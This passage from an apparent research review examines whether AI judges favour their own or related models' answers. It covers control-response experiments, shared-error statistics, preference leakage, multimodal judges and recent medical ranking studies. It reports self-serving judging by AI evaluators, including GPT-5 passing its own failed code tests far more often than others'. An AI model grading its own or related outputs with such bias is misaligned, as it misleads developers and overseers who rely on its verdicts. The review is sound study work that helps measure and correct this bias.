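In the plain-language summary for their conference, Roytburg and colleagues describe 89.6% as the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference, but in the paper it is an average reduction in the harmful rate. Of the 54 results in their main table, each for one judge on one dataset, 28 remain statistically significant. If no judge favoured itself and the controls were fair, a test at the 5% level would produce only about three significant results.

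The headline figure also depends a little on how the reductions are averaged. Where a judge preferred the control to its own answer, the reduction counts as more than 100%. Averaging the published reductions without the news summaries gives almost exactly the headline figure, and capping each reduction at 100% lowers that average to about 85%.

A larger problem is that the 89.6% reduction starts from the harmful rate, which includes random votes. Much of the 89.6% is therefore error that some other measures, such as Pombal and colleagues' ratio, already exclude. It would be wrong to cut estimates based on those measures by the same percentage.

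Roytburg and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for judging error, based on how uncertain the judges were. They measured this by entropy, which for a judge that votes for one answer with probability $p$ is:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when the judge is certain, to 1, when it is evenly split. On questions the judges had got wrong, their entropy was similar whether they were judging their own answer or a control, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. The researchers take this as a sign that favouritism was not driving the votes. But entropy measures only how unsure a judge is and ignores the direction of its vote. A judge that gave its own wrong answer a 70% chance and the control a 30% chance would have an entropy of 0.88 in both cases, despite favouring its own answer by 40 points. Similar entropies are therefore compatible with self-preference.

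### Whether the control responses are equally bad

The results on news summaries suggest that the controls can be a poor match for the judge's own answers. An unbiased judge with well-matched controls should score close to zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both score between −17.8 and −22.8 points on each of two datasets.

The controls may have been better than the summaries they replaced. GPT-4's controls came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all released more than a year after GPT-4. A summary by one of these models could lose to the same opponent and still be better than GPT-4's losing summary. The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide which summaries were worse. If GPT-5.2 favoured summaries by other OpenAI models, it would have rated only the clearly poor ones as worse, which would make the controls look better. The rerun therefore weakens the evidence that GPT-4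 favours its own summaries, but doesn't show that GPT-4 is impartial.

For strong judges, a mismatch could work the other way. A strong model's wrong answer may contain better reasoning than a typical control model's wrong answer, so a judge could prefer its own for good reason. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter sets of controls on the mathematics, factual and programming questions, which help check this. The table gives the average difference in points for four judges, with the standard error in brackets. The "two closest models" are those nearest to the judge in overall accuracy.

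| Judge | All controls | Two closest models | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 (1.5) | −3.8 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.1) |

With controls of similar ability, the preference shrinks for all three large judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still about two standard errors above zero. Differences in the quality of the wrong answers may therefore explain some of the preference that remained after the main control. But these estimates are imprecise, and all three judges could easily have a real bias of several points.

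The last column is harder for a sceptic to explain. The judge's answer and the control reach the same wrong conclusion, so a judge that merely agreed with the conclusion should accept both equally often. The three large judges still favoured their own version by 8 to 14 points. At least for these judges, then, the "shared belief" that Mahbub and Feng proposed cannot be the whole explanation. Something in the wording or reasoning must also have mattered, perhaps a familiar style, a sign of authorship or a more persuasive argument.

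### Whether the samples are large enough

Strong models make few mistakes on these benchmarks, so the judges of most interest have the fewest examples. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point difference on MATH500 comes from 20 examples, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. The preference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Small samples also affect the results that lost significance. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers on MATH500 by 9.4 points, but with only 29 examples the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. This finding counts as one that did not survive, although its estimate is larger than many that did. So the fact that about half the findings lost significance doesn't mean that half the judges were unbiased. The 21 results in the table that are at or below zero, including the four for news summaries, are better evidence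 of unbiased judging.

The large samples have a different problem. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, the researchers report 1,476 examples, but the dataset they reused had 500 instructions and this judge faced only one rival, so the count must include the same instruction several times, perhaps with different controls. If the significance test treats these repeats as independent, its p-values are too small. This would matter little for the largest differences but could matter for translation, where two of the three judges have a difference of only about three points.

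### Why larger judges look fairer on one measure and more biased on another

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference and recommended them as judges. In their data, self-preference beyond what answer quality justified fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same answers, and their control reverses the trend. All the judges below faced Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval.

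| Qwen2.5-Instruct judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges accepted worse answers about half the time, whichever model wrote them. The 32B judge rejected most worse answers, but it was about twice as likely to accept one of its own as to accept a control answer. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest rate of harmful self-preference of the 11 judges, 50.1%, but none of it remained after the control. Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 25.8% but the largest difference after the control, 10.3 points.

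The larger model is still the better choice for accuracy, since it votes for its own worse answers less than half as often as the smallest model does. But a larger share of its remaining error is in its own favour, and averaging many verdicts tends to cancel random errors but not errors that favour one model. The caution about matching applies here too, because a 32B model's losing answers may be better than those of its controls.

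Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They tested 20 models on their pairs of nearly equal answers. To exclude judges that guess, they first gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points out of 10, and kept only models that chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Among these, more capable models often had at least as much self-preference as weaker ones. The researchers call judges that can recognise quality but still favour their own answers "Machiavellian", although the test does not show that they intend to deceive.

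This result is evidence against the idea that self-preference is only incompetence, but it doesn't rule it out. A judge that can spot a gap of 2.5 points may still be guessing when two answers are almost equally good. Those guesses could consistently favour its own answers if some feature of style influenced them, though purely random guesses would not.

### What the control removes along with error

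Roytburg and colleagues write that their paper "does not dispute the existence of self-preference", and recommend that future research start from the self-preference that remains after the control. They found that the bias persisted most in language-understanding questions, instruction following and translation. The difference was also significant for all three judges on TruthfulQA, at 9 to 12 points.

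Because controls from the judge's own family could hide family preference, the researchers repeated the comparison without any controls from the judge's developer. The average difference rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so those controls had been hiding very little family preference.

But models from different developers can resemble one another. Awuni and colleagues point to evidence that judges favour the outputs of models that behave like them, as well as their own. If a judge likes the typical style of a chat model, that preference raises its votes for its own answer and for the control by similar amounts, so the difference between them can be close to zero. The judge could still be unfair to a person, or to a model with an unusual style.

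## The view that judges favour related and similar models, not only themselves

A judge without an answer key has to work out the right answer itself. If it makes the same mistake as another model, it will probably mark that model's answer correct. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise the writer or find the wording familiar. On this view, judges favour models that make similar mistakes, and self-preference is the extreme case because a judge's own answers are the most likely to share its mistakes.

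### How shared mistakes raise a score

Suppose a judge marks another model's answers to 100 four-option questions by comparing them with its own. The judge answers 80 questions correctly and the other model answers 60 correctly.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other model right | 55 | 5 |
| Other model wrong | 25 | 15 |

If the two models choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 answers correct, 4 too many. In general:

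$$\text{judged accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=P(\text{both wrong, same answer})-P(\text{model right, judge wrong})=0.09-0.05=0.04$$

A closely related model that made the same mistake on all 15 questions would score 70. A stronger model tends to lose marks because the judge rejects every right answer to a question that the judge itself got wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often real models share mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But that is unlikely to explain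 the most extreme case, in which a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

They then took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and used its answers as the answer key. Each of these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This calculation assumes that a judge accepts only answers that match its own, whereas a real judge reads each answer and may find it convincing or notice a mistake in it.

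### Similar models get higher scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't just reflect accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often by chance. For two models that are each 50% accurate, the minimum is only 25%. The researchers' measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

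$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and $n$ is the number of options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. With ten options, chance agreement is 0.81 for the two strong models and 0.28 for the two weak ones. If each pair agreed on 88% of questions, the strong pair would have a CAPA of 0.36 and the weak pair 0.83. Unlike an older measure, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

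Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families graded 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate similarity and true accuracy. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

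Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.65 (Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma judges). Squaring these figures suggests that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

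A judge's bias towards related models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge was far too lenient to both, but more so to its relative, which put the weaker model first.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. The name may suggest more than the experiment can establish, because they calculated similarity on the same questions that the judges graded. A judge that merely checked each answer against its own would produce the same pattern. The control responses that Roytburg and colleagues used would count much of this as ordinary judging error, since the judge is also prone to accept a similar model's wrong answer.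 The distinction hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the similar model gets undeserved marks either way. The study is also correlational, and the researchers note that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's ability.

Shared mistakes also limit how much one model improves when trained on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

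### Models trained on the judge's text

Training a model on a judge's writing can make it resemble the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour such "student" models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base versions, which had not had chat training that might include another model's text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

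For two judges A and B, each with its own student, the preference leakage score is:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

$W_{AA}$ is the win rate judge A gives its own student, and $\bar W_A$ is the average of the win rates both judges give that student. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins, the score would be about 24%. Both judges see the same answers, so better writing by one student doesn't raise the score on its own.

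For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6%. The researchers then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text:

| Who wrote the student's training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
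| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong when an earlier student wrote the training text, so a judge can favour a model that was never trained on the judge's own writing. For the same-series result, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the last row, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These are also weaker judges, and their less consistent verdicts could have lowered the score, so the more distant relation may not fully explain the drop to 2.8%.

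The score depends on which two judges the researchers compare. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. For Llama 3.3 and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. A score near zero doesn't show that both judges were impartial, because the score would also be zero if GPT-4o and Llama both favoured GPT-4o's student by the same margin. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences despite coming from different developers.

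Li and colleagues also tested whether the judges could recognise their students' text. The judges' accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, mostly around or below chance. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carried traces of the training text that the judges couldn't report, which fits the familiarity view better than the recognition view.

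To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers. In a rerun with GPT and Gemini, removing distinctive style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers, but surface features probably explain a good part of the preference. The preference was smallest for questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for programming and writing. Shared mistakes would affect questions with definite answers most, so leakage seems to work mainly through style.

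The effect also depends on how the student learns from the judge. Fine-tuning on the judge's written answers produced the score of 23.6%. When the judge only chose the better of two answers for the student to learn from, the score was 5.2%. Putting a few of the judge's answers in the student's prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. Mixing in other text reduced the effect in proportion, but the researchers found no amount of the judge's text small enough to be safe.

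Newer judges may not always favour related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test of a dental-hygiene chatbot that used two small models trained on text by Claude. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on such text, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to those from GPT-6.1 Sol as the amount of training text grew. No quality measure showed this rise for both models. However, the smallest training set already had 1,000 examples. If those were enough to teach Claude's style, adding more would have made little difference.

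### Preference within a model family

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to check the quality of the judged answers, which neither of these studies did. They applied the regression described earlier to their 5,364 human-rated outputs.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs higher grades than the human ratings justified, while Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Both the GPT and the Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inflated grades to both older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference.

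Llama 3 8B under-rated its own outputs, mainly on faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the material provided. The human raters saw little difference between models in faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave low grades for it, especially to their own outputs.

The self-preference was small, at about 0.02 on a scale where most average grades fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could change which came first. The results stayed broadly the same when the researchers controlled for length or left out the two weakest models. Self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was larger for logical correctness than for most other qualities, as would happen if judges repeated their own mistakes.

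Awuni and colleagues compared four open model families and found that each, including Llama, got more support from its own judge than from the other three judges. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The Llama difference is the smallest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.0 points, so it doesn't conflict much with the earlier null result. The two studies also used different Llama versions and judging formats.

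The family preference remained after accounting for human verdicts on the same answers, but the judges' familiarity with the text accounted for much of it. Judges gave each token of a related model's answer an average probability of about 0.50, against 0.25 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of familiarity to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61% but was still statistically significant. The remaining effect could reflect something other than familiarity, or only that the researchers measured familiarity on the first 400 characters of each answer. They warn that familiarity did not necessarily cause 61% of the effect, since some common factor could make related models' answers both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

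A smaller test with newer judges gave mixed results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a 2026 study of AI agents that explain parts of neural networks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored agents built on four models. The study found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. On description quality, the Gemini agent led the GPT agent by 0.12 under GPT-5.4 and 0.09 under Gemini, the opposite of what family preference would predict. On task accuracy, its lead was 0.12 under GPT-5.4 and 0.23 under Gemini, as family preference would predict, though both judges ranked the four agents in the same order.

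### Judges that read images as well as text

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in models that handle images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers first put each judge's average scores on a common scale, to remove differences in strictness, and then did the same across the judges for each caption writer, to remove differences in quality. A positive result means a judge favours a writer more than the other judges do.

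All 12 models favoured their own captions, both with and without the human captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a perfect score even though the caption mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most other judges gave that caption a lower score than usual.

Four of the models were built on Qwen language models, and they tended to favour one another. Nine of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time. But hardly any of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive scores. One of the four, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, while Qwen comes from Alibaba, so someone choosing a judge by its developer's name would miss the relation.

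LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two of its successors. One reused a trained component that connects images to text, along with some of LLaVA-1.5's training data. The other used data written by a later LLaVA model. Shared components and shared data are both plausible causes, but the study can't separate their effects.

Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers. They suggest that one model may have learned from text connected to the other, but the companies have not disclosed enough about their training data for anyone to check.

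The adjusted scores show which judges favour which models more reliably than they show how strong each preference is. They measure each preference relative to the spread of scores for that writer, so one extreme judge can make all the other preferences look smaller. Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.93, when the researchers left out LLaVA-1.5, which had scored it unusually low. The study covers only image captions.

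### Why another developer's model may not be an independent judge

A judge from another company is the obvious way to avoid self-preference and family preference, but it works less well if models from different companies make the same mistakes. Several studies suggest that stronger models share mistakes more often.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Kim and colleagues found the same after controlling for developer. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

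These studies used answers to test questions, but verdicts by 2026 models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known preferred answers. Each model was 91–93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

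For two judges that are each wrong on a share $p$ of the pairs, with an error correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.08$ and $\rho=0.56$, both judges are wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. So when one of these judges is wrong, a second judge from another company is also wrong about 60% of the time.

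Among the six frontier judges tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. On this test, using a judge from a different company did not make errors more independent. The correlation between frontier judges' errors and those of small open models was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so an evaluator who switched to them would gain independence and lose accuracy.

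Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of RewardBench's labels were wrong and all the strong judges chose the truly better response in those pairs, their errors would correlate at about 0.36 even if the judges were otherwise independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their small open judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would matter little. On a second dataset, about safety, the three frontier judges were only 71% accurate and their errors correlated at 0.60. There they may share a standard that differs from the human raters', which is still a problem for anyone who wants to know what people prefer.

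In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement between models about how to read a text, measured above a baseline, rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so models may be converging partly because they are all getting better at the task.

Errors that many judges share also reduce the value of asking several of them. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth:

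$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their ten small judges (five open models with two prompts each) had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

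A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether two models are independent, and measuring their similarity may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) did this by compressing text. If two models' responses to a prompt take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the responses share patterns of wording and structure. Tieman and Markou measured this for 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts, correcting for length and for which characters appear. They also checked which models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

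Models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, so an evaluator can use the measure to help choose between candidate judges, but not to establish that two of them are independent. The result links the two main explanations in this section, since models that write alike also tend to make the same mistakes. A judge could favour a similar model both because its style is familiar and because it makes the mistakes the judge would make.

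Shared mistakes are hard to notice without an outside standard. One common check is to ask a model the same question in several ways and look for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check fails when models share a mistake and make it consistently, because their answers don't contradict each other.

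## What tests on newer models show about the rival explanations

The rival explanations lead to different predictions. If self-preference mostly reflects merit or judging error, a judge should treat its own bad answer no better than another model's equally bad answer to an equally hard question. If recognition is the cause, a judge should favor its own text over equally familiar text by others. If self-preference is a form of incompetence, it should shrink as judges improve. Much of the early evidence came from models from 2023 and 2024, but newer tests include judges as recent as GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

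### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write outputs and judge them by rubric scoring. They used 541 prompts from IFEval and 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, the judge had to say whether a given program would pass each test. On HealthBench, the reference judgement was the five-model vote described earlier.

The table gives each judge's accuracy on the code tests, how often it marked programs as passing tests they had failed, and its self-preference ratio on all three benchmarks. Ratios in bold have a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1.

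| Judge | Accuracy, code | Passes own failures, code | Passes unrelated models' failures, code | Ratio, code | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | **20.15** | 1.47 | **1.54** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | **1.78** | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | **1.71** | 1.15 | **0.90** |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | **5.97** | 1.30 | 1.00 |
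| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | **1.34** | 1.12 | **0.71** |
| Qwen3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | **1.06** |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | **1.17** | 1.05 | **0.80** |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | **1.08** | **1.10** |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | **1.03** |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | **2.21** | 1.06 | **0.96** |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | **1.30** | **1.12** |
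| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | **1.54** | 1.03 | **1.16** |

GPT-5 failed 337 code tests but, as a judge, marked 128 of them (38%) as passes. It also passed unrelated models on 252 of the 17,722 tests they had failed, a rate of 1.9% when averaged across models. Its rate for itself is 20 times as high, largely because the rate for unrelated models is so low, but the gap of 36 percentage points is also large.

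The confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.57 to 24.58, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it as if every test were independent, but each problem has 32 tests on average, and one faulty program can fail many of them. GPT-5's 337 failures may therefore come from only a few dozen programs.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are statistically significant. The strong judges had few failed outputs of their own to over-rate, and the Gemma judges passed nearly every failed output, whichever model wrote it. Getting 11 of 12 ratios above 1 would be unlikely by chance if the judges were independent, but they aren't quite, because they all judged the same outputs.

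On HealthBench, four judges have ratios significantly below 1. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, wrongly passed 17.0% of its own failures but 24.1% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 again has the highest ratio.

The researchers also measured the effect on HealthBench scores by taking the difference between a judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracting the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. GPT-5's bonus would not have changed first place, because GPT-5 already led the next best model by 71.2 to 63.0 on the reference scores. Lower in the ranking, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B were within 1.5 points of one another, and a bonus of that size would have reordered them.

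A judge with a ratio below 1 can still score itself too high overall, and one with a ratio above 1 can score itself too low. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of 0.80 but gave itself 2.6 points too many, while Gemma 3 27B has a ratio of 1.10 but gave itself 1.1 too few. This can happen because the ratio counts only undeserved passes, while the score also drops when the judge wrongly rejects something, and some criteria carry more weight in the score than others.

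Judges favored their own outputs slightly more on HealthBench criteria that describe faults, such as being too wordy. On these criteria, the odds of over-rating an output rose about 8% more for the judge's own outputs than for others', a ratio of about 1.08. The topic of the criterion seemed to matter more. The corresponding ratio was above 2 for emergency referrals and global health, and 6.5 for communication, though the interval for communication ran from about 1.1 to 38.

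### Whether authorship matters when quality and difficulty are equal

A rival explanation is that GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, and the data partly support it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on programs that the 12 judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios within bands of difficulty, counting programs as harder when the judges' average accuracy was lower.

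| Judge | All programs | Accuracy 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio but little of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5's ratio falls but stays far above 1 in the three harder bands, where most of its failures are, while Claude's ratio hardly changes. The results for gpt-oss-120b are erratic, with a ratio close to 1 in the 50–60% band but 8.36 in the band below it, which the table leaves out.

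The choice of comparison models also affects the ratios. On HealthBench, when the researchers compared judges only with models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. When they included only criteria that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed, GPT-5's ratio was between 1.30 and 1.46.

All these checks measure how hard an output is for judges in general, not for the judge that wrote it. GPT-5 may have failed a test because it misunderstood the problem, and it may misunderstand the problem the same way when it judges. Another model's program can fail the same test because of a different bug that GPT-5 notices easily. The results are strong evidence that general difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but they don't rule out the possibility that a judge repeats the mistake it made when writing the output.

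Researchers could separate the two explanations by having another model write new programs with exactly the same bugs as GPT-5's faulty ones. If GPT-5 accepted both versions equally often, its leniency would come from repeating the mistake when it judges. If it still accepted its own more often, something about its authorship or style would matter too.

The newest large test on open-ended answers is the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which eight models ranked their own and one another's answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The middle two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

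| Judge | Average rank of its answers from the other seven | Average rank it gives them | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
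| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers by rank. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place, which helps explain why its figure looks moderate. Scores can mislead because some judges mark more strictly than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them above 94% of competing answers, so it was probably just marking strictly.

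The effect doesn't seem to depend on the marking criteria. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without the five criteria they had used before, the average bias was 1.26 places. The bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a much smaller spread between medical specialties than between judges.

A second experiment used 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and Mistral Small played the patient. The same eight models then ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. Qwen3.5 122B's conversations ranked first after two turns and last after eight, but the model still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

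This study can't establish which judges are right. If GPT-5.6 Sol is better than the others at recognizing a good medical answer, and writes better answers as a result, it would be justified in ranking itself high. Doctors could test this by ranking the same answers without knowing who wrote them, and Ansari and colleagues have started such a review but not finished it. If the doctors, like the other judges, place Sol's answers between fourth and fifth, Sol is biased, but if they place them near the top, the other judges have undervalued them.

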